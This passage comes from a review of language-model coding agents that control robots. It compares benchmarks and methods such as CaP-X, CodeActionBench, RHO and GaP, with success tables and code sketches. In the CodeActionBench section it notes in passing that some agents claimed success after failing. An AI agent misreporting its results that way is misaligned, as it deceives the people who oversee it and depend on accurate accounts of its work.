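| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

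Human feedback moderately improved the ratings of both REvolve and Eureka on all three tasks. By the Elo formula, raters would choose the version with human feedback over the automatic version in 57% to 60% of comparisons for REvolve and 61% to 67% for Eureka. Human feedback also raised scores on the hand-written task metrics, so the higher ratings didn't require worse task performance.

The new raters make this result more convincing, because the policies couldn't have adapted to their tastes. But Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds for each search and ran every test in simulation. Raters watching short videos can also miss rare failures. They rated REvolve almost as highly as the human driver, but the policy trained with its best reward lasted only 135 steps in heavier traffic.

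Training the policies may take more resources than collecting the judgements. Each round required 200 comparisons, while training the 16 driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors.

### Finding the problem before deployment

A vision-language model can do some of this checking automatically, as in *RDA* (2026). Li and colleagues report that RDA and Eureka had similar success rates on the humanoid tasks, but RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka scored 0.47.

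GPT-4.1 rated each video four times to get these scores, but human ratings of the same videos would show how far to trust them.

Watching a simulation can reveal some problems before they appear on a real robot. A person or a vision-language model could have seen the Go1 dragging its hip, even though it scored high on the task metric. Other problems depend on differences between the simulator and the real world, so a video of the simulation may not show them. Running a policy with altered friction, mass or motor strength can expose some of these. DrEureka runs such tests, but it uses the results to choose training conditions, not to reject unsafe policies.

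DrEureka also has no way to predict which of its 16 configurations will work best on the real robot. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest developing a method that predicts real performance from simulation. They could try every policy on robots that cost less than $10,000 each. Testing every policy would be much harder to justify with a heavy humanoid or a robot working close to people.

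## How much of the success comes from functions that people wrote?

DrEureka relied on engineering advice that people put in its prompt. With policy code, people help less visibly by writing the functions that the program calls. If a robot already has a function that stacks objects in a given order, a language model can build a tower with one line of code. A high success rate is then better evidence that the function works well than that the model programs well.

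Fu and colleagues designed CaP-X to separate what the language model contributes from what human-written functions contribute. They point out that early systems used functions such as `stack_objs_in_order()`, and that nobody had systematically measured what happens without them.

### One lift, written twice

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a red cube. With the high-level primitives in CaP-X, the program is short:

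```python
pos, rot = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
open_gripper()
goto_pose(pos, rot, z_approach=0.1)     # come in from 10 cm above
close_gripper()
goto_pose(pos + [0, 0, 0.25], rot)      # lift 25 cm
```

With low-level primitives, the same lift looks like this:

```python
cam = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
rgb, depth = cam["images"]["rgb"], cam["images"]["depth"][:, :, 0]
masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(rgb, "red cube")
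mask = max(masks, key=lambda m: m["score"])["mask"]
grasps, scores = plan_grasp(depth, cam["intrinsics"], mask.astype(int))
grasp = cam["pose_mat"] @ grasps[np.argmax(scores)]
pos, rot = grasp[:3, 3], rot_to_quat(grasp[:3, :3])

open_gripper()
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos + [0, 0, 0.10], rot))
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos, rot))
close_gripper()
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos + [0, 0, 0.25], rot))
```

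The first seven lines do the same thing as a single call to `sample_grasp_pose`. They take a picture, find the pixels that belong to the cube, get possible grasps from a grasp planner, and choose the one with the highest score. The model also has to write its own `rot_to_quat` function, which converts a rotation into the four numbers that `solve_ik` takes.

The model can make an error in any of these lines. For example, the grasp planner returns positions relative to the camera, and multiplying by `pose_mat` converts them to positions in the room. If the camera points straight down from one metre above the table, a cube whose grasp point is 5 centimetres above the table is 95 centimetres from the lens. A program that omits the conversion may send the gripper to a height of 95 centimetres instead of 5.

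Rotations can go wrong in a similar way. A rotation is written as four numbers, and `solve_ik` takes them in a different order from the one normally used by SciPy, a standard Python library. A gripper that points straight down is (0, 1, 0, 0) for `solve_ik` but (1, 0, 0, 0) in SciPy. If a program passed the SciPy version to `solve_ik`, the gripper would point straight up, because `solve_ik` treats (1, 0, 0, 0) as no rotation.

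High-level primitives prevent these mistakes, but they also limit what the model can do. For example, `sample_grasp_pose` hides how the robot finds the object, so the model can't write a backup plan for that step. With low-level primitives, one program for wiping up a spill first prompted a vision model called Molmo to point to the "brown spill". If that failed, the program searched the image for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid".

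### Removing the help in stages

CaP-X includes CaP-Gym, a collection of 187 simulated tasks in which an agent writes a Python program, the simulator runs it, and the agent may then write another. Seven of these tasks form CaP-Bench, a more controlled test. The seven tasks are to lift a cube, stack two cubes, rearrange a stack, wipe up a spill, insert a peg, lift an object with two arms, and pass an object from one arm to the other.

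Fu and colleagues tested 12 models released by the end of 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran 100 trials of each task at each of several tiers, which differ in how much help the model gets. In the tiers whose names start with S, the model writes one program. In those that start with M, it can write more programs after seeing what happened, but the simulator never resets the scene, so if the robot knocks a cube over, the next program has to deal with it.

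| Tier | Primitives | How the program finds objects | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact data from the simulator | None |
| S2 | High-level | Vision models and a depth camera | None |
| S3 | Low-level | Vision models and a depth camera | Usage examples |
| S4 | Low-level | Vision models and a depth camera | None |
| M1 | High-level | Vision models and a depth camera | Printed output and error messages |
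| M2 | High-level | Vision models and a depth camera | As M1, plus camera images for the model |
| M3 | High-level | Vision models and a depth camera | As M1, plus a written description of the scene |
| M4 | Low-level | Vision models and a depth camera | As M3, plus usage examples |

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. Programs also crashed more often with low-level primitives, but Fu and colleagues found that crashes explained only part of the drop. Many programs ran without errors and still failed the task.

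Some steps change more than one kind of help. Moving from S2 to S3 replaces the high-level primitives but also adds usage examples, which can be very helpful. For instance, the example for the grasp planner covers almost all of the first seven lines in the low-level program above. S2 and S4 are easier to compare because neither has examples and only the primitives differ. S4 had the lowest success of all, so the results clearly support the claim that human-written abstractions help.

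No model's single attempt matched the human-written programs, which averaged 88.5% after debugging. Writing and debugging them took less than a day for a simple task such as stacking cubes, but two to three weeks each for peg insertion and the two-arm handover. Some of that time went into comparing primitives and updating programs when the tools changed. The programmers were part of the team that made the benchmark, so they probably knew the tools unusually well.

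### Seeing what went wrong

A second attempt can replace some of the missing help. In M1, the model gets the program's printed output and any error messages, and most models did better with this feedback than in S2. Successful agents often added print statements to check an object's position or compared the heights of two cubes to see whether one was on top of the other.

In M2, models that could read images received camera images of the scene after each program, but they succeeded less often than with text alone. Fu and colleagues suggest that models use code and images together poorly because they rarely train on code paired with pictures of what a robot did, but they didn't test this explanation.

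M3 replaces the images with text. Given the task, a separate vision-language model first describes the scene. After each program runs, the model compares the new image with the previous one, describes what changed, and judges whether the task is complete. Fu and colleagues call this visual differencing. M3 gave better results than M1 or M2.

One demonstration with a physical arm shows why a description can help. The instruction was to put a blue cube on a yellow one, but the blue cube was at the bottom of a tower, with the yellow cube above it and a green cube on top. According to the description, the robot would probably have to move the green cube and then the yellow one before it could reach the blue one. The description thus included much of the plan, and the coding model wrote a program that followed these steps.

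Part of the advantage of text over images comes from better vision, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions for all the coding models, whereas in M2 each model had to interpret the images itself. M2 also lacked the separate judgement about whether the task was complete. The experiment shows that this kind of description is useful, but not that text is always better than images.

Gemini 3 Pro did better in M4, where it had low-level primitives and feedback, than in S2, where it had high-level primitives but only one attempt. In some cases it did as well in M4 as in M3. People can therefore leave out some of the ready-made functions if a strong model has time to find and correct its mistakes.

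### CaP-Agent0

Fu and colleagues combined what had worked into an agent called CaP-Agent0. It uses low-level primitives, revises its programs over several turns, and gets descriptions from visual differencing. It also adds a small library of functions and a way to combine several candidate programs.

The library consists of the nine functions mentioned earlier. To build it, the researchers collected the successful S3 programs from all 12 models, extracted the functions the models had written, and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out the useful ones that recurred. With this library, the agent no longer has to rewrite `rot_to_quat` and risk getting it wrong.

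At every turn, the agent also generates nine candidate programs, three each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model call combines them into one. This seems to make the first program more careful. In the stack-rearranging task, the grasp planner sometimes returned a position close to the robot's base. A single model added a check for this only after a failed attempt, while the combined program already had a backup grasp in case the planner found nothing suitable.

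CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. These are the success rates for the version that used all three models:

| Task | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100% |
| Stack two cubes | 98% |
| Lift a cube | 97% |
| Rearrange a stack | 89% |
| Lift with two arms | 74% |
| Pass an object between arms | 20% |
| Insert a peg | 0% |

The average is 68.3%, about 20 points below the human average. Most of the shortfall comes from peg insertion and the handover, the two tasks on which the human programmers spent weeks. Adding a prompt that told the agent to act as an experienced debugger didn't help, and the average with it was 65.4%.

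There are two reasons to be careful with the result on the other tasks. CaP-Agent0 could inspect the scene and write new code during a trial, while the human programs had to run as written. CaP-Agent0's library also came from successful programs for the same seven tasks. Most of the functions are too general to give away a solution, but tasks not used to build the library would be a stronger test.

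Fu and colleagues ran two such tasks in a simulated home, where a wheeled robot had to find an object and pick it up. CaP-Agent0 did at least as well as a human-written program on both. It picked up a radio in 56% of trials, compared with 36% for the human program and 24% for a single program in the S3 tier. For a soda can on the floor, the rates were 72%, 72% and 32%. The human program often drove so close to the radio that the robot lost sight of it, while CaP-Agent0 moved the robot to get a better view. Each task had only 25 trials, so the lead on the radio amounts to five more successes.

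### What people still provide

CaP-X's low-level primitives are lower-level than functions like `sample_grasp_pose`, but they still include some of the best robot software available. SAM 3 finds the pixels that match a phrase such as "red cube". Contact-GraspNet is a neural network trained to turn a depth image into possible grasps. PyRoki calculates the joint angles. The language model doesn't have to work out how to recognise a cube or where the robot's fingers could hold it.

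The functions also include small corrections that are hidden from the model. `plan_grasp` moves every proposed grasp 12 centimetres along the gripper's axis before returning it, and uses a different range of distances when a setting marks the task as a handover. `solve_ik` allows for the 10.7 centimetres between the robot's hand and its fingertips. Someone had to find out that these adjustments were necessary, which the model would have to do itself in a fully independent test.

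The agents had more help in the physical demonstrations. One robot had a ready-made `goto_pose` and functions for converting between coordinate systems. Fu and colleagues included the conversion functions because models nearly always write their own when none are provided, and sometimes get them wrong. In one demonstration, the robot picked up an apple only after a person told the agent that its first grasp was too high.

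Ready-made functions can also cause failures. When Fu and colleagues tested CaP-Agent0 on LIBERO-PRO, SAM 3 often confused a can of alphabet soup with a can of tomato sauce. The movement functions didn't plan around nearby objects, so the arm sometimes knocked things over before it reached its target.

### CodeActionBench

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes much more of this help. Its agents control a simulated two-armed robot using ordinary colour images from cameras on its head and wrists. They have no depth camera, exact object positions, separate model to find objects, or grasp planner, so they must work out from the images where each object is and how to hold it.

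Without a depth camera, the agent needs another way to measure distance. One method is to move a wrist camera and compare the images from before and after. If the camera moves sideways by b metres and a point shifts by s pixels, the distance to that point is

z = f·b/s,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 300 and the camera moves 5 centimetres. A point that shifts by 30 pixels is 50 centimetres away. If the agent marks the point badly and measures a shift of 27 pixels, the answer becomes 55.6 centimetres. An error of three pixels is then enough for the gripper to close in front of the object or collide with it.

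A ready-made function does this calculation, but the agent has to choose the movement and mark the same point in both images. The agent can also measure the height of a surface by lowering the gripper until the two touch.

People still provide a lot, including 29 functions that the agent can call. Some of these calculate positions from marked pixels, draw a proposed gripper position on an image, check whether the arm can reach it, and move the arm there. The first prompt also lists three ways to measure distance without touching anything. The motion planner prevents the arms from hitting each other but ignores the table and the objects, so the agent has to avoid those.

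The benchmark has 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls, opening a laptop, hanging a mug on a rack and pouring balls from one bin into another. Each task limits the number of function calls and how long the robot can move. A hidden program checks the outcome, but the agent never receives the result, and some agents claimed success after failing. The researchers wrote a solution for each task to confirm that it was possible. These solutions used the same functions and limits, but their writers could see the exact object positions.

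Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, with three attempts at each task. Of the 675 attempts, 184 (27.3%) succeeded.

| Model and harness | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time | Calls that ran a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 73.3% | 22 | 15 | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, shared harness | 49.3% | 19 | 7 | 85.6% |
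| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 45.3% | 14 | 9 | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, shared harness | 20.0% | 8 | 3 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shared harness | 16.0% | 9 | 1 | 18.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, shared harness | 14.7% | 6 | 2 | 35.2% |
| Grok 4.6, shared harness | 12.0% | 6 | 1 | 15.6% |
| Kimi K3, shared harness | 12.0% | 5 | 0 | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shared harness | 2.7% | 2 | 0 | 25.3% |

Astra's result shows that one general model can do much of the work that specialised vision and grasping software did in earlier systems. The models performed very differently with the same remaining functions, which suggests that those functions alone don't solve the tasks.

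However, part of the difference may come from the limit on calls. Agents could call the functions one at a time or combine several in a program, and a whole program counted as one call. The four most successful combinations used programs for most of their calls and ran out of calls in 6.3% of attempts, compared with 56.5% for the other five. Some of the weaker models may have understood the scene well enough but used up their calls on single steps. A higher limit would help to show whether this happened.

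Astra's lead also can't be credited to the model alone, because Astra ran only with Codex CLI, which let it do extra calculations without using up calls. Claude Opus 5's success rates with two harnesses differed by only four points, although it solved five more tasks at least once with the shared harness.

Each task kept the objects in the same places in every attempt. Three attempts therefore show how consistently an agent handles that arrangement, but not whether it could solve the same task with the mug on the other side of the table. The researchers also didn't repeat the tasks with a depth camera and a grasp planner, so the results can't show how much those tools would have helped.

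### Where the attempts failed

Lyu and colleagues recorded the positions of the arms and objects throughout each attempt. They used these records to assign each of the 491 failures to the first stage where something clearly went wrong.

| Stage | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper didn't clearly reach the right place | 280 | 57% |
| It didn't clearly gain or keep control of the object | 77 | 16% |
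| It reached the right place, but the step failed or came undone | 122 | 25% |
| Only the gripper's final state was wrong | 6 | 1% |
| Not enough evidence to decide | 6 | 1% |

Reaching the wrong place accounted for 38% of the failures of the three strongest agents, Astra and the two versions of Opus, compared with 62% for the other six combinations. More than half of the failures of each of these three agents came later, when the robot had to hold an object, place it precisely or keep it where it was.

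The records can't confirm that an agent misread the images when its gripper never reached the right place, though that is an obvious explanation. The agent may also have run out of calls or asked for a movement that the planner rejected. The stage also includes attempts that picked up an object correctly but never reached the place where it belonged.

The agents measured distance in different ways. Astra compared images from two camera positions in all 75 of its attempts and felt for surfaces with the gripper in only six. Opus used touch in most of its attempts, 71 with one harness and 67 with the other. Astra's method can work without disturbing the objects, but this doesn't prove that the method caused its higher success. Astra may simply be better at marking the same point in two images.

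### When the positions are given

*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that gives the model the exact positions of the relevant objects, which should solve most of the problem if finding objects were the main difficulty. GPT-5.5 gets these positions from the simulator, along with camera images, and writes a function that sets the target angles of the arm's joints at every time step. After 50 steps, it gets new images and positions and writes another function, up to about ten times in an episode.

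The system has a helper function for moving the hand to a chosen position, but no grasp planner, so the model has to set how low the hand goes and when the fingers close. In one function for picking up a box of chocolate pudding, it set the hand's height to 11.8 centimetres. The fingertips are about 10 centimetres lower, which puts them around 1.8 centimetres above the zero point of the simulator's height scale. The pudding's position doesn't determine that height, so the model has to take the shape of the hand into account and estimate how far down the box the fingers should close.

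These guesses were often wrong. Naouali and colleagues examined 75 episodes in which the robot had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. In 55 of them, the gripper closed near the object at least once without lifting it. The robot later lifted the object in 15 of those episodes but never did in the other 40. After one miss, the model wrote in its code that the fingers had closed before the hand was low enough. All 778 pieces of code that the model wrote compiled, so syntax errors didn't cause the misses.

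The system succeeded on 20 of 57 tasks (35.1%), with one episode per task. When the model could write only one function for the whole episode, it succeeded on two (3.5%). Part of this gap may come from the prompt, because its worked examples each cover one stage of a task, such as closing the gripper, and are poor preparation for writing a complete program.

The paper also reports that the confidence intervals for the two versions don't overlap in any of its three groups of tasks, but this is true only for the 30 kitchen tasks, of which the system solved 10 with revision and 1 without. In the two smaller groups, it solved 6 of 10 simple picking tasks with revision and 1 without, and 4 of 17 living-room tasks with revision and none without. The paper's own method gives overlapping intervals for these counts. The evidence for revision is therefore strong overall but weaker within each group.

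In CaP-Bench's S1 tier, the model also has exact information about the objects, but it can call `sample_grasp_pose` to get a complete grasp. VLCP's model gets the position and has to work out the grasp itself. The two systems used different models and tasks, so their scores aren't comparable. But VLCP's missed grasps suggest that high-level primitives help partly by handling details other than finding the object, such as the height of the hand and when the fingers close.

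## Should the program be fixed in advance or rewritten while the robot acts?

In the VLCP tests, GPT-5.5 solved ten times as many tasks when it acted as a runtime agent, able to write new code during an episode, as when it had to write everything at the start. The alternative is to revise the program beforehand and give the robot a frozen version. According to *MotorMind* (2026), revising code during a task causes delays, but a program fixed in advance can't adapt to unexpected changes.

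Frozen programs also take very few resources to repeat, and people can test the exact code that the robot will run. These programs can still respond to what the robot sees, but, as *ACE-CaP-0* explains, only through rules already in the code. They can fail when no rule covers a situation, such as a cup lying on its side.

### Time spent thinking

*PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) timed both approaches on a physical two-armed robot. Coding agents developed programs by trial and error on the robot, and the researchers then froze the programs. A runtime agent called PyRUA-Lean instead wrote its code during the task.

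The frozen program took a median of 2.99 minutes to stack five blocks and unstack them. The runtime agent took 13.7 minutes and spent 10.6 of them waiting for the model, which accounts for nearly all the extra time. On tic-tac-toe, the runtime agent took about five times as long as the frozen program. On an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the frozen program took about 17 minutes, and the runtime agent didn't finish within two hours.

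These times do not include development. The agents took about 1.5 hours to first succeed at collecting blocks in a bowl, and 45 hours to first succeed at pushing a T-shaped object into position.

The delay in waiting for the model matters more when conditions change quickly. *Agentic RSR* (2026) reports that this delay limits how well its robot responds to rapidly changing contacts, such as a part that starts to slip or jam. A runtime agent can write a loop that checks the force many times a second, but it can't improve that loop until the model replies.

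### Events that no branch covers

Every frozen program that Wang and colleagues' agents wrote failed at one task, plugging an Ethernet connector into a port. After ten days of development, the agents still had no program that could do it alone, and all four recorded scripted attempts had failed. When GPT-6 Astra checked the result of each stage and decided what to do next, 10 of 17 attempts succeeded. People also reviewed some of the steps, so the successes may not be due to the model alone.

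Ge and colleagues ran a more controlled test on five simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each controlled the robot in two ways, using the same motion tools. In one, the model inspected the scene, tried out calls without moving the robot, and wrote a single program with branches for different results, which then ran without the model. In the other, the model chose one tool at a time and saw its result before choosing the next.

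The programs succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes, and the runtime agents in 28. For 17 combinations of task and layout, only the runtime agent succeeded, and for one, only the program did. This is strong evidence that feedback helped. But the models never got to run a whole program, watch it fail and fix it before the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback has to come during the task or could come from practice beforehand.

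A clear advantage of practice is that the agent can reset the scene after a mistake. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) points out that editing code during an episode doesn't undo what the robot has already done. If the robot drops a glass, a runtime agent can write better grasping code, but the glass may already be broken.

### RHO: revising a whole repository in simulation

Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, revised the program only during practice runs. Their method, Robotics Harness Optimization, develops a repository, a folder of program files that work together. One file might choose a routine for each task, while others find objects, plan grasps or move the arms. A coding agent can change several files at once, which helps when fixing a failed grasp requires both a better position estimate and different retry code.

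In each round, the search picks an existing repository as the parent, and the agent edits a copy of it, the child. The agent can run the child in the simulator, read error messages and ask for a description of what changed in the scene. The search then runs both versions on the same small batch of practice trials and accepts the child if

Σ s(child, t) > Σ s(parent, t).

The sums cover every trial t in the batch, and s is the simulator's reward, from 0 to 1. Suppose the parent scores 0.3 on a lifting trial and 0.5 on a stacking trial, while the child scores 0.2 and 0.7. The child wins by 0.9 to 0.8, even though it is worse at lifting. Elmaaroufi and colleagues found that progress stalled with more than two trials in a batch.

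Two trials are weak evidence about a program, so accepted repositories also run on a larger validation set. The search uses these results to maintain a Pareto frontier, a set of repositories that are each the best at something. Here is an invented example:

| Repository | Lifting | Stacking | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

C has the lowest average, but it is best at handing an object from one arm to the other, so the search keeps it and a later round can build on it. Suppose a new repository, D, scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. It matches A on lifting and beats B on stacking, so the search drops both and keeps C and D. After the last round, the search selects the repository with the best average, which here is D.

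Elmaaroufi and colleagues tested RHO on the seven Robosuite tasks in CaP-Bench. RHO's final repository succeeded in 70.0% of trials, and no model wrote or corrected code while the robot acted. CaP-Agent0 had reached 68.29% with up to 66 model calls per trial, but only 24% when it had to write one program without feedback.

| Successes in 100 trials | RHO | CaP-Agent0 with feedback |
|---|---|---|
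| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lift a cube | 98 | 97 |
| Stack two cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Pass an object between arms | 86 | 20 |
| Rearrange a stack | 54 | 89 |
| Lift with two arms | 53 | 74 |
| Insert a peg | 1 | 0 |

The two averages are nearly the same, but RHO and CaP-Agent0 do well on very different tasks. RHO had 66 more successes than CaP-Agent0 on the handover, but 56 fewer on rearranging a stack and lifting with two arms combined. Without the handover, CaP-Agent0 would lead by 76% to 67%. RHO also practised on ten of the 100 layouts for each task, so 70 of its 700 test trials used layouts it had already seen.

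Still, the result shows that practice beforehand can replace much of the thinking during a task. The code in the final repository has branches for many of the problems that a runtime agent would have to solve on the spot. If the usual object detector gives a low score, the program tries a different vision model and other cameras. It accepts a grasp only if the arm can reach both the grasp position and the lifted position. When a check shows that a step failed, it retries with a new plan. *Program Distillation* (2026) also supports preparing in advance, since its frozen programs scored higher on average across 27 control tasks than methods in which a model made decisions during the task.

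The evolutionary search took 200 rounds and cost $2,821 in model use. A single coding session with the same model, GPT-5.5, cost $3.19 and produced a program that succeeded in 30% of trials. Elmaaroufi and colleagues conclude that the search is necessary, but it had a far larger budget. A fairer test would compare it with the best program from hundreds of separate coding sessions.

RHO's experiments were all in simulation. Elmaaroufi and colleagues expect the programs to work on physical robots after someone adapts the perception functions and retunes the constants, but they haven't tested this.

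### GaP: practising for one repeated job

A $2,821 search makes more sense for a robot that will do the same job thousands of times. *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) focuses on "variational automation", meaning repetitive jobs in which the objects and their positions vary, such as packing different groceries at a fixed station. The operator already knows the workstation, the shapes of the objects and roughly where they can appear, so agents can build a simulation to practise in.

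In GaP (Graph-as-Policy), agents build the program as a graph of connected steps, called nodes. One node might take a picture, another might find a pan in it, and a third might plan a grasp. Some connections pass data between nodes, and others determine which node runs next. The agents choose from a library of 51 skills.

Every node declares the types of data it takes and returns. For example, an object detector might return a mask, which marks the object's pixels, and a 3D box around the object. A movement node takes a pose, meaning a position and an orientation. If an agent connects the mask to the pose input, an automatic check rejects the graph before anything moves. The check doesn't cover whether the chosen pose is a sensible place to hold the pan, so the system also runs the graph in simulation.

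For this practice, GaP creates many versions of the scene and runs the graph in all of them at once. Agents study the failures and edit the graph, with the aim of increasing

J = w_s · [success] + w_t · (success rate / cycle time),

where the weights w_s and w_t set the balance between reliability and speed. The system tests each edit on 100 new scenes and rejects it if the success rate falls or the cycle gets longer.

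In one task, a robot had to turn on a stove, put a pan of popcorn on it, take the pan off and turn the stove off. The first graph succeeded 33% of the time, and most failures happened because the gripper missed the pan. The agents changed the grasp planner, then had the detector look for the pan's handle, and finally adjusted where the robot put the pan down. After ten rounds of practice and up to 150 minutes, the success rate reached 94% in simulation, and a physical robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts.

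Practice also made the robot faster at putting a requested grocery item in a basket. It went from 50 to 124 cycles an hour, while its success rate stayed at 97%.

Chen and colleagues compared GaP with four other systems on simulated grocery tasks. Two were VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. The others were TiPToP, a task-and-motion planner, and CaP-X, which here means a single coding agent that received only a picture and an instruction.

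| Success rate | GaP | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | TiPToP | CaP-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions | 95% | 96% | 97% | 22% | – |
| Items moved within a 20 cm square | 95% | 78% | 90% | 29% | 7% |
| Item and basket swapped | 97% | 15% | 26% | 24% | 5% |
| All changes combined | 97% | 20% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Packing six items, varied positions | 98% | 18% | 18% | 46% | 1% |

The VLAs did slightly better than GaP in the original positions and much worse in most of the others. They had been trained on demonstrations in which the objects hardly moved, whereas GaP's designers gave it object models and the range of possible positions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with CaP-X is unfair for this reason. Both GaP and CaP-X also used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that may have needed GaP's structure more than a stronger model would.

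These results are weak evidence about practice, because GaP used its first graph for the grocery comparisons. The popcorn task is better evidence, because success there rose so much between the first graph and the last.

GaP also performed nearly as well as a graph that an expert engineered by hand. In a simulated factory task, two arms had to lift a crate, turn it over and put it on a washing machine. GaP succeeded in 143 of 150 trials, compared with 148 for the expert's graph, and took almost the same time.

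Even a small failure rate can matter when a robot repeats a task many times. A physical robot using GaP inserted a USB-C plug in 121 of 130 attempts. When it had to fill seven ports in ascending order, it made 32 of 35 insertions but completed only two of five sequences. Chen and colleagues say that GaP isn't yet reliable enough for industry, where robots typically handle 500 units an hour.

### Rewriting between trials

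The model can also rewrite the program between attempts. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), Claude Code wrote a controller that ran without the model for a whole trial. Claude Code then received images from key moments, a log of the stages the robot reached, and the controller's code. It had to identify the main failure, decide whether the cause was in the vision code, the control logic or the settings, and write a new controller.

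The first controller for lifting a cube never lowered the gripper to grasp it. The agent found that the vision code misjudged depth by 2.5 centimetres and corrected for it. In the next trial, the gripper reached the cube but pushed down while closing. The agent changed the code to hold the gripper still as it closed, and the robot then succeeded in that trial and four repeats. Another task required only two calls to the model. The robot couldn't find a cola can because the code looked for silver, and the can appeared red on camera. After the first fix, the robot headed towards the bin because it had a red marker, so the agent made the code select the largest red area.

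Stacking two cubes was harder. The first seven versions all failed while the agent adjusted the movements. It eventually noticed that the position errors were too large to fix this way, and found a wrong sign and a wrong camera conversion in the vision code. Success reached 91% by the twentieth version. In the remaining failures, the gripper knocked the lower cube while placing the upper one. The agent identified this cause but never found a way to prevent it.

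This approach lets the agent study an entire failed attempt without making the robot wait in the middle of a task. It requires the same task to come up repeatedly, and someone or something has to reset the scene. It also depends heavily on the agent. When Kumar replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3, the approach failed on all three tasks. All the experiments were in simulation.

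### An agent that stays in charge

In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) put a coding agent in control throughout the task. The robot had a depth camera on its wrist and another overhead. The agent had seven commands for taking pictures, reading the robot's state, moving the arm, and opening or closing the gripper. None of them found objects or planned grasps, so the agent had to write code for that during the task.

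In one trial, the robot had to assemble eight parts into four pairs, and a tube fell over when the gripper released it. The agent tilted the gripper by 15 degrees for the next pickup, stood the tube upright and moved the gripper away to check that the tube was stable. Before inserting a pin, the agent enlarged a camera image to check the alignment, then lowered the pin in small steps. The trial took 48.6 minutes, with 68.2% of that time spent on reasoning and 23.5% on movement.

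Jia and colleagues also tested an accelerated version that makes fewer calls to the model. The agent submits a short sequence of measurements and movements at once, and the software runs them one after another. If a measurement fails or the arm ends up in the wrong place, the sequence stops and the agent decides what to do. These are the results with GPT-6 Astra, where times and costs are averages for successful trials only:

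| Task | Standard: successes | Time (min) | Cost | Accelerated: successes | Time (min) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37.2 | $16.62 | 5 of 5 | 7.6 | $3.82 |
| Build a pyramid | 10 of 10 | 21.6 | $11.69 | 5 of 5 | 10.0 | $4.19 |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 20.6 | $9.92 | 5 of 5 | 6.6 | $2.82 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28.2 | $14.93 | – | – | – |
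| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 37.9 | $21.07 | 5 of 5 | 17.1 | $7.52 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11.1 | $8.24 | 4 of 5 | 3.6 | $1.69 |
| Fold a towel, ends one at a time | 5 of 5 | 50.8 | $24.14 | – | – | – |
| Fold a towel, both ends together | 3 of 5 | 21.4 | $7.46 | – | – | – |

The standard agent succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of the eight configurations, even though it hadn't practised them and the objects started in different places. This is impressive for physical tasks that include throwing and folding. But the agent took 20 minutes to build a small pyramid, which would be too slow for most practical uses. The accelerated version cut the average time by more than half on all five tasks Jia and colleagues tried it on. Its success rates were similar, although five trials per task are too few to rule out a moderate loss of reliability.

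### Frozen programs on the same tasks

Jia and colleagues also adapted GaP and ASPIRE, which saves lessons from failed programs, to their robot. They built simulations of three tasks for both systems to practise in. ASPIRE could then refine its program on the physical robot before the researchers froze the program. All three methods used GPT-6 Astra.

| Task | GaP, simulation | GaP, robot | ASPIRE, simulation | ASPIRE, robot | Runtime agent, robot |
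|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble two pairs | 8 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assemble four pairs | 1 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Build a pyramid | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The samples are small, so the two-pair difference could be due to chance, but the gaps on the other two tasks are too large for chance to plausibly explain.

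ASPIRE shows that tests in simulation can be misleading. Its pyramid program worked every time in the simulator but only once in ten trials on the robot, even after being refined on the robot. Jia and colleagues suggest that the fixed program couldn't adapt when objects changed position or actions went wrong. The assembly also left little room for error, because the tightest pair had a gap of only 0.73 millimetres on each side.

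GaP was already failing in simulation, often because its software couldn't find joint angles for a movement or didn't recognise a part. It had done much better on its own benchmarks. These tasks may be harder, but GaP may also have been poorly adapted to them. Jia and colleagues had more reason to get their own system working well than to tune its rivals, so the developers of GaP and ASPIRE might have achieved better results with their systems.

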